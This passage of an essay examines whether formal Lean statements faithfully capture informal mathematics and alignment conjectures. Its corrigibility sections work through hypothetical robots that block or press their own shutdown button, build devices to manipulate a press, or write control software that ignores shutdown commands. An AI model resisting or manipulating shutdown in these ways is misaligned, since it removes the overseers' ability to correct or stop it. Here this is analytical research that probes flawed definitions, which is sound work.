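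In their view, a faithful translator must refuse to translate the remark if N does not exist. So for any equation the author might have chosen, the translator has to find out whether N exists.

### Beyond the halting problem

For a given n, a program can look for a solution by trying all combinations of natural numbers in turn. If a solution exists, the program finds it and stops. Otherwise it runs forever, and watching it run can't show that no solution exists. Deciding whether a program will eventually stop is called the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve it for all programs.

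Suppose a magic device could solve it anyway. We could then use the device to check n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and stop at the first n without a solution. But if every n has a solution, this search also runs forever. The device can't determine whether that will happen, because it works only on ordinary programs, and a search that uses the device is not one.

To show that every method fails, not just the obvious one, Bastounis and colleagues use the theorem that answered Hilbert's tenth problem, a question about whole-number equations. For any program P, one can write down a polynomial q such that the equation q(n, x₁, …, x₉) = 0 has a solution exactly when P stops on input n. For this equation, N exists exactly when P runs forever on at least one input. Logicians already knew that even someone with the magic device could not always decide whether a program stops on every input, so that person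 could not always decide whether N exists either.

An author can also define N by a longer condition, in which "for every" and "there is" alternate several times. Each alternation requires a stronger device, which solves the halting problem for programs that use the previous device. Since the conditions can be arbitrarily long, no device in this sequence handles them all. This is what Bastounis and colleagues mean when they call faithful translation harder than any computational problem.

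### What the theorem rules out

The theorem applies only to a translator that must answer correctly for every possible equation, so it gives no information about any particular one. The equation x² + y² = n, for example, can be settled by hand. Most of the faulty statements in benchmarks and in the Erdős collection had much simpler causes, such as a forgotten zero.

The translator in the theorem must also always answer, either with a faithful translation or with a refusal. The theorem doesn't apply to a translator that may answer "I don't know". For example, such a translator could translate a remark only after finding a particular n and a proof that the equation has no solution for that n. It would then never translate a remark about a number that doesn't exist, but it would sometimes fail to translate a remark that could be translated.

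A mathematician who had to sort all such equations would face the same problem, and nobody has shown that people can solve problems that no program can. The theorem is therefore no reason to prefer human checkers to programs.

A translator can also avoid the decision by making the existence of N a hypothesis:

```
∀ (n : ℕ) (r : ℚ), IsLeast {m | B m} n → r = 1 / (n + 1) →
  (r + 1)^2 = r^2 + 2*r + 1
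```

Here `B m` means that the equation has no solution for m. In words, if n is the least such number and r = 1/(n + 1), then the identity holds. The translator can write this without knowing whether N exists. If the author also meant to claim that N exists, the translator can add that claim. The result may be false, but it would still be a faithful translation. Bastounis and colleagues would accept neither version when N does not exist, because they hold that the remark then has no faithful translation. Their reading of the remark is reasonable, but the translator doesn't have to share it.

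If N does not exist, the added hypothesis can never hold and the formal statement is vacuous. Deciding whether it is vacuous is the same undecidable problem as before, so the theorem implies that no program can detect every vacuous statement.

### The regress of specifications

Even a program with unlimited computing power would need something to compare the formal statement with. The wording of the original question may not determine its intended meaning, as with Erdős Problems 75 and 741. That meaning also depends on the conventions of the field and the author's intentions, neither of which is given as a formal text.

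El Louadi calls the resulting difficulty the "grounding regress". To prove that a formal statement S matches a question Q, one needs a formal version of Q, say S′. A program might prove that S and S′ are equivalent, but whether S′ matches Q is the original problem again, and a third version would only repeat it. Eventually someone must judge, without a proof, that a formal statement means the same thing as the question. El Louadi takes the idea from James Fetzer, who argued in 1988 that a proof about a program cannot guarantee how a physical computer will behave, because the computer is not a formal object.

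Before a program can prove that a statement is faithful, somebody must define "faithful" formally, and that definition can also be wrong. Under the definition in *The Faithfulness Gap*, for example, `2 = 2` is a faithful translation of Fermat's Last Theorem. Software specifications, which formally describe what a program should do, have a similar problem. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) recommends reviewing and testing them carefully, including by fuzzing, which means running software on large numbers of generated inputs.

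El Louadi concludes that checking faithfulness cannot be mechanized even in principle, but the regress shows only that the chain must end in a judgment instead of a proof. It does not show that a person has to make that judgment. An AI judge that reads the question and the Lean code also makes one, and experiments can show whether it errs more often than an expert. But those experiments need correct labels for comparison, and so far the labels have depended on people at some point.

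Some matches between an informal idea and a formal one are hardly disputed, and the theorem of Bastounis and colleagues depends on one of them. Strictly speaking, the theorem applies to Turing machines, a formal model of computation. Concluding that no AI system can do the task requires accepting the Church–Turing thesis, which states that Turing machines can carry out every procedure that people would informally call an algorithm. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, writes that he knows of no seriously proposed counterexample.

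### Kreisel's squeezing argument

There is something close to a proof of the match for at least one informal idea. In 1967 the logician Georg Kreisel argued that the informal notion of logical validity coincides exactly with a formal one.

A statement is valid in the informal sense if its logical form alone makes it true, whatever its other words mean. For example, "If every A is a B, and c is an A, then c is a B" is valid. "If everyone admires someone, then there is someone whom everyone admires" is not valid, because it becomes false if we replace people with natural numbers and "admires" with "is less than". Every number is less than some number, but no number is greater than every number.

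Kreisel's argument concerns first-order logic, in which "every" and "some" refer to individual objects but not to sets of them. It also uses the notion of a structure, which is a set of objects together with a meaning for each name and predicate. The natural numbers with "is less than" are a structure. Eastaugh (2026), in *From foundations to applications*, sets out the argument in three premises:

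1. If a statement has a formal derivation, it is informally valid. People accept this because each rule of derivation leads only from truths to truths.
2. If a statement is informally valid, it is true in every structure. A structure in which it was false would be a counterexample.
3. If a statement is true in every structure, it has a formal derivation. This is Gödel's completeness theorem.

The three premises form a circle, so a statement with any one of these properties has the other two. The informal notion is "squeezed" between two formal ones that turn out to be the same.

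By the completeness theorem, a statement that is true in every structure has a derivation. Any statement with a derivation is true of collections of every size, and so is informally valid. This is not obvious, because a structure's objects form a set, and some collections, such as the collection of all sets, are too large to be sets. Without the theorem, we could not rule out a statement that is true in every structure but false of one of these larger collections.

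*Squeezing arguments* (Smith, 2010) gives a version that requires people to accept even less. They need only agree that a statement is not valid if it is false under some interpretation in the natural numbers. They can disagree about larger and stranger structures, because the proof of the completeness theorem shows that any statement without a derivation is false under some interpretation in the natural numbers.

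People still have to accept the premises, and some don't. Constructive mathematicians reject the law of excluded middle, that every statement is either true or false, so they deny that every classical derivation establishes a valid statement. Others object to the rule that anything follows from a contradiction, because the conclusion may be unrelated to the premises. Smith also asks whether "the cup contains water, so it contains H₂O" is valid. This inference can't lead from truth to falsehood, since water is H₂O, but its logical form doesn't guarantee that.

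For this reason Smith thinks the argument doesn't apply to people's first, unrefined idea of validity. They must first sharpen it somewhat, for example into truth under every reinterpretation of the non-logical words, and others could reasonably sharpen it differently. The philosopher Hartry Field had presented the argument as covering the intuitive notion itself. Bezerra and Venturi (2021), in *Squeezing arguments and the plurality of informal notions*, agree with Smith at least that such arguments don't single out one informal notion of validity.

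Eastaugh explains that the mathematical premise of Kreisel's argument, the completeness theorem, is false if only computable sets exist, so anyone who accepts the argument must also accept that there are sets no program can compute.

How far this answers the regress depends on what one expects of a proof. Kreisel compared his method to "philosophical proof", and *On the methodology of informal rigour* (Dean and Kurokawa, 2021) describes it as a general procedure of collecting principles that people already accept about an informal concept, looking for further ones, and then using a theorem to draw conclusions that the principles alone would not give. In the mailing-list discussion *Counterfactuals in relative computability theory*, Chow (2016) objects that only the part about precisely defined concepts is mathematics, and that somebody still has to affirm the link to the informal concept.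 He is right, but that judgment is now much easier, because people have to accept two simple principles instead of deciding directly whether two notions coincide.

Formalizers can use the same approach on a smaller scale. For Mathlib's zeta function, readers need to recognize only two familiar properties, because a uniqueness theorem shows that these determine the function. Another example comes from OpenAI's counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which depends on Kazhdan's property (T). A group has this property if, whenever it acts on a space of vectors, preserving length and barely moving some vectors, it leaves some nonzero vector fixed. Lean sorts its objects into levels called universes, and El Louadi points out that OpenAI's definition considers only spaces in the same universe as the group. If that left out some very large spaces, groups without the property might satisfy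 the definition.

El Louadi leaves it to experts to say whether this restriction in the definition is harmless. For countable groups it is, and Lean could check the proof. If a countable group fails the test on some huge space, that space contains a sequence of vectors that the group moves less and less. These vectors and their images under the group generate a much smaller space, which also contains no fixed vector, so the group fails there too. A copy of this smaller space exists in Lean's lowest universe.

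A proof of a conjecture needs only one of the two implications in a squeeze. If everyone agrees that the formal statement implies what the author conjectured, proving it settles the question, even if the statement is stronger than necessary. For example, proving Erdős Problem 728 for arbitrarily large C was useful because it also covers the reading with a small C. A refutation needs the other implication, from the conjecture to the formal statement.

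### Proof as a social process

In 1979 the computer scientists De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that agreement among people is what makes mathematics reliable. People come to trust a theorem because others have read the proof, looked for mistakes, simplified it, taught it and used it. In their view, formal proofs that programs are correct can't earn trust this way because they are too long and tedious for anyone to read. They also cited the complexity of specifications as an argument against formal verification.

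DeMillo and colleagues had opened an earlier version of the paper with a question from the logician J. Barkley Rosser, who asked how anyone could show that a precise definition of logical correctness matches his "vague intuitive feeling" for it. Kreisel's argument is a partial answer to this question. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport replied to the 1979 paper in a letter. In a later note on that letter, *Letter to the Editor*, he grants that the paper made excellent observations but objects that it left readers to choose between ignoring verification and believing in a version of it that only its most naive supporters defended.

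DeMillo and Lipton (2026) returned to the subject in November 2026 with *The Industrialization of Noise*, a response to OpenAI's release of 722 papers the month before. They argue that the formal specification of an open problem is a large and delicate piece of software. If an AI system misreads a boundary condition while writing the specification, it can produce a flawless proof of a trivial or irrelevant problem, and mathematicians then have to spend days studying the definitions to learn whether the system interpreted the problem correctly.

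The Erdős cases support this warning. But DeMillo and Lipton also predict that, for truly interesting theorems, the definitions will never be found free of errors and formal provers will always report failure. The certified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, released the same month, contradicts this prediction. The social process that the 1979 paper describes did take place, but it was applied to Mathlib's short statement of the hypothesis rather than to the proof.

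The best reply to the social-process argument is that statements are usually far shorter than proofs, and anyone can inspect a public statement without trusting whoever wrote the proof. Of the ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026, the shortest statement is 1,117 bytes long and adds only three definitions of its own. The statement for Connes's conjecture is 223 lines long, which El Louadi calls an afternoon's work for the right reader. The reply is weaker for statements that depend on thousands of lines of definitions, such as that of the Hodge conjecture.

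Public inspection can find subtle points even in careful work. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture bounds the density of a packing of spheres inside a ball of radius r by

π/√18 + c/r,

where c is a constant. According to El Louadi, a reader named Scharf noticed in 2017 that c may depend on the packing, whereas the intended statement has a single c for all packings. This doesn't undermine the conjecture. For any one packing, c/r shrinks to 0 as r grows, so the density in the limit is at most π/√18 either way. A single constant would add only a guarantee of how fast this happens.

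However, publishing a statement doesn't guarantee that a competent person will read it. Within a day of OpenAI's August release, a critic claimed that the groups in the counterexample to Connes's conjecture fail a condition the conjecture requires. Four weeks later the dispute was still unresolved, and some participants were asking language models which side was right. El Louadi believes that reading the formal statement would not have been enough to resolve it, but also reports that the statement includes the disputed condition and defines it in the standard way. If so, the kernel's acceptance of the proof had already shown that the groups satisfy the condition, and a specialist could have answered the critic by confirming the definition.

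To involve such readers, DeMillo and Lipton propose that a company with an important result send someone to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society to explain it, defend its formal definitions and answer questions from the floor. This would test the specification directly and is compatible with checking the proof in Lean. Benjamin Friedman's *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) describes a proof as a dialogue between a prover and a skeptic, with Lean as a mechanical skeptic. Lean can check that every step is justified, but questioning what the speaker means by a word requires a human audience, or perhaps an AI judge.

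### Euler's formula and its monsters

Sometimes the speaker doesn't know yet. Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of mathematics, wrote *Proofs and Refutations* (1976) about such a case. Euler had stated around 1750 that a polyhedron with V vertices, E edges and F faces satisfies V − E + F = 2. A cube, for example, gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Other solids with flat faces do not fit:

| Solid | V | E | F | V − E + F |
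|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Picture frame made of four bars with slanted joints | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 |
| Cube with a cubical cavity inside | 16 | 24 | 12 | 4 |

Euler had no definition that excluded the frame or the hollow cube. DeMillo and Lipton write that he took polyhedra to be convex and in one piece, but that the concepts needed to say so precisely did not yet exist. Mathematicians spent another hundred years on counterexamples and what Lakatos calls "monster-barring", changing a definition to exclude an unwelcome example.

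They could also have kept the frame and changed the formula. For a solid with no cavities, g holes through it, and faces that are all simple polygons, V − E + F = 2 − 2g, which gives 0 for the frame. A formal version of Euler's claim is true for convex solids but false for all solids with flat faces, while the version with 2 − 2g is true and more general than the convex one. If Euler had only convex solids in mind, the convex version is the faithful one, but neither a reader nor a program can tell whether he did from the word "polyhedron" alone.

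DeMillo and Lipton use this history to argue against formal proof, and expect that nobody will keep discussing how to repair faulty definitions. The history supports formalization at least as well. Formalizers have to choose a definition at the start, and they often discover quickly when they have chosen badly. For example, formalization work exposed missing conditions in Erdős Problem 978 and in theorems from the *Annals of Mathematics*, which people then supplied. A counterexample shows that something has to change, but whether to narrow the definition or generalize the formula depends on which theorem people want.

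## Why loosely worded alignment conjectures are especially exposed

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that do what the people responsible for them intend. Researchers in this field have conjectured, for example, that advanced AI systems will pursue goals, or that it is possible for a capable system to have no reason to stop people from switching it off. Words such as "agent", "goal" and "corrigible" (roughly, willing to accept correction) don't have settled definitions today, much as "polyhedron" didn't in Euler's time, so a formalizer has to choose definitions as well as translate.

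A bad choice of formalization is hard to notice. *Agent foundations*, an essay about the part of alignment research that studies what agents are, explains that mathematics doesn't require axioms or theorems to reflect anything in reality. Lean accepts an alignment theorem that reflects nothing in reality, even though such a theorem is useless.

Proving many alignment conjectures also requires finding a definition, because they state that some formal notion of explanation, or of safe shutdown, exists and has certain properties. A prover can supply a useless notion that has those properties, much as it could answer a repaired miniF2F problem with "all pairs that satisfy the equation".

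In older fields, known examples help researchers catch definitions that nothing satisfies. *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026), a geometry paper with a Lean proof, warns that its new definitions could be unsatisfiable, in which case its theorems would apply to no shape. Somebody could rule this out by constructing the Wolf spaces, which are known examples, in Lean, but nobody had done so yet. Alignment researchers have no such examples. No existing agent is uncontroversially corrigible, so they can't test a definition of "corrigible" against one.

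Mathlib also helps less with alignment conjectures. *Lean Atlas* (2026) describes a tool that lists the definitions a person must read to know what a theorem means. It treats Mathlib as trusted and lists only the definitions a project adds. That list may be empty for a theorem about prime numbers, but for one about corrigible agents it will include nearly every important term, and few people know both Lean and the alignment literature well enough to judge those definitions. However, most of the people who posed these conjectures, unlike Erdős, are alive and can say what they meant.

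### Every policy maximizes some utility function

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, and the expected utility of an action is the average of these numbers, weighted by probability. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences among gambles satisfy a few consistency conditions chooses as if maximizing expected utility. Someone with inconsistent preferences can lose money. For example, a person who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples would pay a penny for each of three trades and end up with the apple they started with. Some people have used arguments of this kind, called coherence arguments, to predict that advanced AI systems will pursue goals.

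A policy is a rule that picks an action based on everything the agent has observed and done so far. Suppose a formalizer takes "has a goal" to mean "maximizes the expected value of some utility function". Then "every policy has a goal" means that for every policy there is a utility function for which no other policy does better. One can prove this at once with the constant utility function 0, because all policies tie under it.

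Requiring the policy to do strictly better than any policy that behaves differently excludes the constant function, but another construction still works for every policy that doesn't use chance:

U(history) = 1 if every action in the history is the one the policy would choose, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows the policy gets an expected utility of 1, and one that departs from it with probability 0.1 gets 0.9. The policy maximizes U even if it is pointless, such as twitching whenever a bird flies past. This depends on U giving 1 only if every action matches the policy. If U instead gave 1 for each matching action, an agent might depart from the policy once to avoid being switched off and get more utility later.

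A robot that twitches at random is a small exception. The expected utility of a random mixture of actions is an average of those actions' expected utilities, so it can't exceed all of them. The robot therefore satisfies only the weaker statement, which allows ties.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used this construction in 2018 to argue that coherence alone does not imply goal-directed behavior. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarizes his argument: any behavior maximizes some utility function, but not all behavior is goal-directed, so maximizing a utility function doesn't make an agent goal-directed. The comment accepts the logic but holds that Shah overlooks an important connection between the two and never formally defines "goal-directed". AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* likewise leaves the term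 open, defining it only as "however you choose to define that, if it doesn't include all behavior".

The construction works because a history includes the agent's own actions. Restricting the utility function changes the result. Suppose there are three rooms in a ring, and at each step an agent can stay where it is or move to the next room. Its utility depends only on the rooms, each of which has a fixed value that the agent collects for every step it spends there. If one room is worth more than another, an agent with enough time does better by walking to the best room and staying there than by circling forever. Circling is therefore optimal only if all three rooms have the same value, in which case every other policy is optimal too.

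With this restriction, "maximizes a utility function" does rule out some behavior. The restriction adds the premise that the agent cares about where it ends up and not about how it behaves on the way. This may well be true of AI systems that developers train to get results, but that is a claim about training, and it doesn't follow from any theorem about consistent preferences. A Lean proof of the unrestricted statement would be correct but would give no information about which AI systems to expect.

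### A shutdown button, one requirement at a time

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) studies what utility function would make an agent shut down when its programmers press a shutdown button, without giving it a reason to interfere with their decision whether to press it.

Suppose a robot's task is worth 10 if the robot finishes it and 0 if the programmers first press a button that switches the robot off, which they will do with probability 1/2 unless the button is blocked. Leaving the button alone has an expected value of 5. Blocking it ensures that the robot finishes but subtracts 1, for a value of 9. A robot that maximizes only this value will block the button.

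One loosely worded conjecture is that some utility function gives a robot no reason to resist shutdown. A natural formal version is that, for some utility function, blocking the shutdown button has no higher expected utility than leaving it alone. The constant function 0 satisfies this, because it gives both actions an expected utility of 0. A robot with this utility function has no reason to resist shutdown, but it also has no reason to shut down or do its task. Because it is indifferent, it might block the button.

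Soares and colleagues list five requirements, which exclude the constant function. The utility function must:

1. reward shutting down after a press
2. not reward preventing a press
3. not reward causing a press
4. reward building other agents only insofar as those agents also obey shutdown commands
5. otherwise reward doing the task.

Adding the requirements gradually shows how many useless solutions each shorter list allows:

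| Requirements | A utility function that meets them | What is still wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Always 0 | The robot has no reason to shut down |
| 1, 2 | 1 for shutting down after a press, otherwise 0 | It would press its own button, which is worth 1 instead of 1/2 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 for shutting down after a press or if there is no press, otherwise 0 | It has no reason to do its task |
| 1, 2, 3, 5 | The task's value if there is no press, 9 for shutting down after one | It depends on the exact numbers and ignores requirement 4 |

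The 9 in the last row can't change much without changing what the robot does. If the robot gets c for shutting down after a press, then leaving the button alone is worth 5 + c/2, blocking it is worth 9, and pressing it is worth c. With c = 9, these are 9.5, 9 and 9, so the robot leaves the button alone. It would block the button if c were below 8 and press it if c were above 10. Soares and colleagues prove both results in general. The safe range also shrinks as the penalty for blocking gets smaller. If the penalty were only 0.1, c would have to be at least 9.8.

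A fixed c also stops working when circumstances change. If the task suddenly becomes worth 100, leaving the button alone is worth 54.5 and blocking it is worth 99. Soares and colleagues therefore examine a method by Stuart Armstrong called utility indifference, which adjusts the payment for each action a. Write T for the value of the task and S for a utility function that rewards shutdown. After a press, the agent receives S + f(a), where

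f(a) = E[T | no press, a] − E[S | press, a].

The agent now expects E[T | no press, a], where E means "expected value", whether or not anyone presses the button. In the example, leaving the button alone is worth 10 and blocking it is worth 9, whatever the probability of a press. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent shuts down after a press, and that it will not give up any task value, as measured by E[T | no press, a], to make a press more or less likely.

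The agent can still press its own button, even though these theorems seem to cover requirements 1, 2 and 3. Suppose the task is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that just watches the coin expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads. The agent therefore builds the arm, because doing so raises E[T | no press, a] from 5 to 10.

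The theorem about manipulation is still true, but it covers only interference that lowers E[T | no press, a], and the arm raises that expectation. Soares and colleagues warn early on that their formula is neither a necessary nor a sufficient description of manipulation, and they found the coin example themselves. But a Lean file might contain only the theorem, perhaps under a name like `no_manipulation`, and the kernel would accept it without the warning or the example.

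Utility indifference also fails requirement 4. Suppose the agent is writing control software for heavy machinery. A version that obeys shutdown commands yields a task value of 10, and one that ignores them yields 10.01. The agent chooses the second version, no matter how much damage the machines would do after the shutdown button is pressed, because f(a) fully compensates it for the loss.

It is unclear how to repair the list because requirements 4 and 5 conflict. Soares and colleagues ask how much task value an agent should give up to ensure that it and its machines can shut down. "As much as it takes" is a bad answer because the agent might then spend its resources repeatedly checking that shutdown is possible. "Shut down" also needs a definition, since machinery that stops halfway through a building job could endanger people nearby.

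Later restatements add a choice between formalizing behavior and formalizing rewards. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) paraphrases the 2015 list partly in terms of behavior, requiring that the agent willingly shut down when the button is pressed and that any agents it builds respect shutdown commands. The 2015 list is about what the utility function rewards. An indifferent agent that blocks the button by chance violates a rule about behavior but not one about rewards, so a proof of one version doesn't prove the other.

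A faithful theorem about this model would also leave open whether shutting down advanced AI will be catastrophically difficult. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines whether the leading informal and formal presentations of the problem support the claim that it will be, and concludes that a clearer account of the problem may undermine some traditional arguments for existential risk.

### A verifier that accepts everything

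The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, wants to explain mathematically why neural networks behave as they do. Its researchers base their belief that such explanations exist on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. For instance, if 3s made up 11% of the digits of π instead of 10%, there ought to be an explanation. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns a restricted version of this principle into a formal conjecture.

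The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which turn a string of 3n bits into another string of 3n bits so that the input can be recovered from the output. A circuit has property P if no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that ends in n zeros. A circuit that scrambles its input at random would have this property only by coincidence, with a probability of roughly e^(−2ⁿ), or about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵ for n = 10. Some circuits have it for an obvious reason, such as a circuit that flips every bit and so turns the final zeros into ones.

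ARC conjectures that there is a fast verifier V, which reads a circuit and a short piece of advice and then accepts or rejects, such that:

- for every circuit with property P, some advice makes V accept
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes V accept.

The advice plays the role of the explanation. Without the clause about random circuits, the conjecture is trivial, because a verifier that always accepts satisfies the rest. In Lean, leaving out the limits on running time and length, the proof takes one line:

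```
example (Circuit : Type) (P : Circuit → Prop) :
    ∃ V : Circuit → List Bool → Bool, ∀ C, P C → ∃ a, V C a = true :=
  ⟨fun _ _ => true, fun _ _ => ⟨[], rfl⟩⟩
```

The verifier is `fun _ _ => true`, which ignores both inputs, and the advice is the empty list. The proof never uses P, so it would work for any other property. Taken alone, the clause about random circuits is just as easy to satisfy, with a verifier that always rejects.

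ARC's first attempt had both clauses, but a trivial verifier could still satisfy it. It concerned circuits with n input bits and one output bit, and the coincidence was that the circuit always outputs 1. Without any advice, a verifier can run the circuit on a few random inputs and accept if it outputs 1 each time. It accepts every circuit with the property. If a random circuit behaved like a random function, seven test inputs would be enough to reject it more than 99% of the time, since 1/2⁷ is about 0.8%. The conjecture would then be true, but the verifier would not explain why a circuit always outputs 1.

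ARC's second attempt used circuits with 2n input bits and n output bits that never output all zeros. This defeats the sampling verifier, because each test would find an all-zero output with a probability of only about 1/2ⁿ. But ordinary random circuits don't behave like random functions, and under some natural ways of generating them, most give the same output for every input. It is then unsurprising that a circuit never outputs all zeros. ARC moved to reversible circuits to avoid this problem.

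The phrase "99% of random reversible circuits" could still mean 99% of all such circuits or 99% of those without property P. Hilton, an ARC researcher, accepts either reading, since random circuits with the property should be extremely rare. But the choice matters if 99% is replaced with 100%. ARC observes that this change would make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP, a famous open question about whether short proofs always exist for certain claims. That is true if the percentage applies only to circuits without property P. If it applies to all circuits, the 100% version is false, because V would have to both accept and reject the circuit that flips every bit. A prover could therefore easily refute a formalization of the 100% version that used this reading.

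*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* uses the reading about circuits without property P. It strengthens the 99% under the extra assumption that each round of checking removes at least a fixed share of the wrongly accepted circuits that remain. If each round removed half of them, 14 rounds would reduce the proportion wrongly accepted from 1% to below one in a million.

V cannot avoid wrongly accepting some circuits. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern. It has property P with probability about 37%. V must accept every such circuit that has the property, but may be unable to distinguish these from the rest, so it will probably accept the rest as well.

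ARC's post also contains an error that someone formalizing it literally would copy. To show that property P is hard to decide, ARC uses a footnote to construct a reversible circuit C′ from an ordinary circuit C. C′ leaves its input unchanged if C outputs 1, and flips the last n bits if C outputs 0. The footnote says that C′ has property P exactly when C is satisfiable, meaning that C outputs 1 for some input. The correct word is "unsatisfiable", because C′ leaves the final zeros in place for such an input, and P fails. The corrected version supports ARC's claim, so the conjecture is unaffected, but a prover would refute the footnote's version immediately.

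The conjecture is hard to test against examples. Neyman, also at ARC, reports that small circuits generated at a reader's suggestion had an obvious structure that made P hold, so they don't challenge the conjecture. A disproof might not produce an example either, since it could show that every verifier misses some circuit without identifying any such circuit.

ARC expects that if the conjecture is true, the usual axioms of mathematics probably can't prove it. A Lean proof would therefore be a reason to look for another verifier like the sampling one. ARC acknowledges the risk that such a verifier may exist, and thinks the statement is more likely to be "true for unsatisfying reasons" than false for unsatisfying reasons.

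### Alignment claims in Lean

Few alignment claims had been formalized in Lean by December 2026, and published accounts rarely record what had to change in a statement. The most ambitious example shows what can go wrong. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) formalizes the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for which textbooks supply the definitions, and then turns to AI alignment, where Li had to invent the definitions.

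Li defines an AI system with aligned preferences by several conditions on how it ranks lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with probabilities. One condition, `safetyConstraint`, is meant to make the system avoid catastrophes. It requires that for every lottery p with some chance of a catastrophe, there is a lottery q that the system likes at least as much. But q can be p itself, so every system meets this condition, including one that likes catastrophes best.

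Requiring the system to strictly prefer q would help a little. The condition would then rule out a catastrophe being among the system's favorite outcomes, but a catastrophe could still be its second choice out of a thousand.

The condition called `deferencePrinciple` should make the system respect human preferences, but it seems to be backwards. It has the form "if humans prefer q to everything they prefer p to, then the system likes p at least as much as q". The first half means that q is at least as good as p in human eyes, so the system should favor q. Suppose people prefer a cure to a plague. With the plague as p and the cure as q, the system must like the plague at least as much as the cure. A system that shares the human ranking fails this condition, and one with exactly the opposite ranking passes. (This assumes that Li writes the preferred lottery first for humans, as the paper does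 for the AI system.)

A constant utility function passes every condition. A system that doesn't care whether people live or die therefore has "aligned" preferences by this definition.

Li's result about reward learning, in which an AI system learns what people want from their choices, has a different fault. Li describes it as proved, but the code declares it as an axiom. It states that a reward model has complete and transitive preferences if it fits a consistent set of data with at least one comparison. This is obvious, even without data, for a model that ranks lotteries by expected utility, because any two numbers can be compared. But in the code that rule is only the default, and a user can give the model any other preferences. For example, if the data contain only the comparison p over q, a model that ranks p over q and nothing else fits them, but its preferences aren't complete. The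 axiom therefore contradicts the definitions, and Lean could use it to prove any statement. The command `#print axioms` would reveal the axiom, but not the faults in the definition of alignment.

A later part of the paper defines a safe exploration policy as one that takes only actions whose "safety value" reaches a threshold. Since any function can assign these values, setting the value to 1 for every action and the threshold to 0 makes every policy count as safe.

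Names such as `safetyConstraint` make these gaps harder to see. *Bennett's Conjecture in Lean 4* (2026) examines which of Spinoza's principles follow from the principle that everything has a reason. An earlier draft had a theorem named `A12_full_NOT_demotable_from_PSR_alone`, but its statement was just `True`. The paper calls this "Lean-as-rhetoric" and replaces such theorems with counter-models, structures in which one principle holds and the other fails. A reader could check an alignment theorem for this problem by replacing every suggestive name with a letter and seeing what the statement still means.

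Two papers from September 2026 are more careful about what Lean has checked. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) is about AI coding systems that improve themselves. One of its theorems bounds a system's error by a product with one factor for each round of improvement. If every factor is at most 0.9, the bound after 20 rounds is at most about 0.12. Lean can check this algebra, but not whether a real system's factors stay at or below 0.9. The paper states such statistical claims as explicit hypotheses, marks them in a table, and includes examples to show that its theorems are not vacuous.

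*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) models how strong penalties can be while human oversight of AI remains effective. Its Lean file proves 17 theorems about nondecreasing functions, without any axioms. According to the paper, Lean has checked only this part, and the inequalities involving functions such as exponentials remain to be formalized. The 17 theorems hold whatever the functions represent, and only the paper's prose connects them to human oversight.

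A conjecture about "natural latents" was checked better. A natural latent is, roughly, a summary of a system that can be worked out from any of its parts and that accounts for everything the parts have in common. The conjecture is that if such a summary involving chance exists, so does one without chance that works nearly as well. An AI system produced a Lean proof, and a reader worried that it had proved something else. But another person had already formalized the conjecture by hand, without seeing the AI system's version, and a small amount of connecting code turned the AI system's proof into a proof of the handwritten version. A careless slip in the statement is therefore unlikely.

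The best record of statements that had to change comes from statistical learning theory, which studies how well patterns found in one set of data apply to new data. *AI4SLT* (2026) reports three false statements that had survived several rounds of review by AI systems. One depended on N(ε), the number of balls of radius ε needed to cover a set. It required a limit on the ratio N(ε)/N(2ε), but assumed only that N(ε) is finite. If a set has a million points, all 1.5ε apart, then N(ε) is a million and N(2ε) is 1, so no single limit works for all sets. Another used a rectangle to bound the area under a curve, which fails if the curve can rise above the rectangle.

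In each case the AI agent kept failing to finish the proof and proposed increasingly drastic rewrites, until people found counterexamples to the statement. *AI4SLT* recommends treating a persistent `sorry` as a reason to reread the statement. Learning theory has standard definitions that make such counterexamples possible. But somebody who suspects that a statement about goal-directed agents is false first has to decide what counts as a goal-directed agent.

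### What a trivial proof is good for

Some questions in alignment research are already precise. *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026) is about what a given number of attention heads can compute, attention being a component of most language models. GPT-5.6 Sol derived the theorems in about nine and a half hours, and Lean checked them. Researchers then edited the code so that others could read and reuse it for interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Attention has an exact formula, so the formalization leaves little room for dispute about what the words mean, though it doesn't settle how much the theorems reveal about real models.

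ARC's conjecture is also precise, though the idea behind it is not. ARC says it isn't attached to this formulation and would revise it if someone found another verifier that trivializes the conjecture. ARC has a practical reason to want to know whether the conjecture is true, since a disproof might persuade its researchers to change direction.

For such conjectures, a quick trivial proof is useful, as it was for Erdős Problem 124. The constant utility function, the verifier that always accepts and Shah's construction each take a line or two, and each shows which requirement is missing. Without them, researchers might have spent months on a definition before noticing that it excludes nothing. A prover can do much of this checking in advance by dropping one requirement at a time and looking for an object that meets the rest. If a constant function or an empty set does, only the dropped requirement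 can rule it out, and people should check that requirement's wording with particular care.

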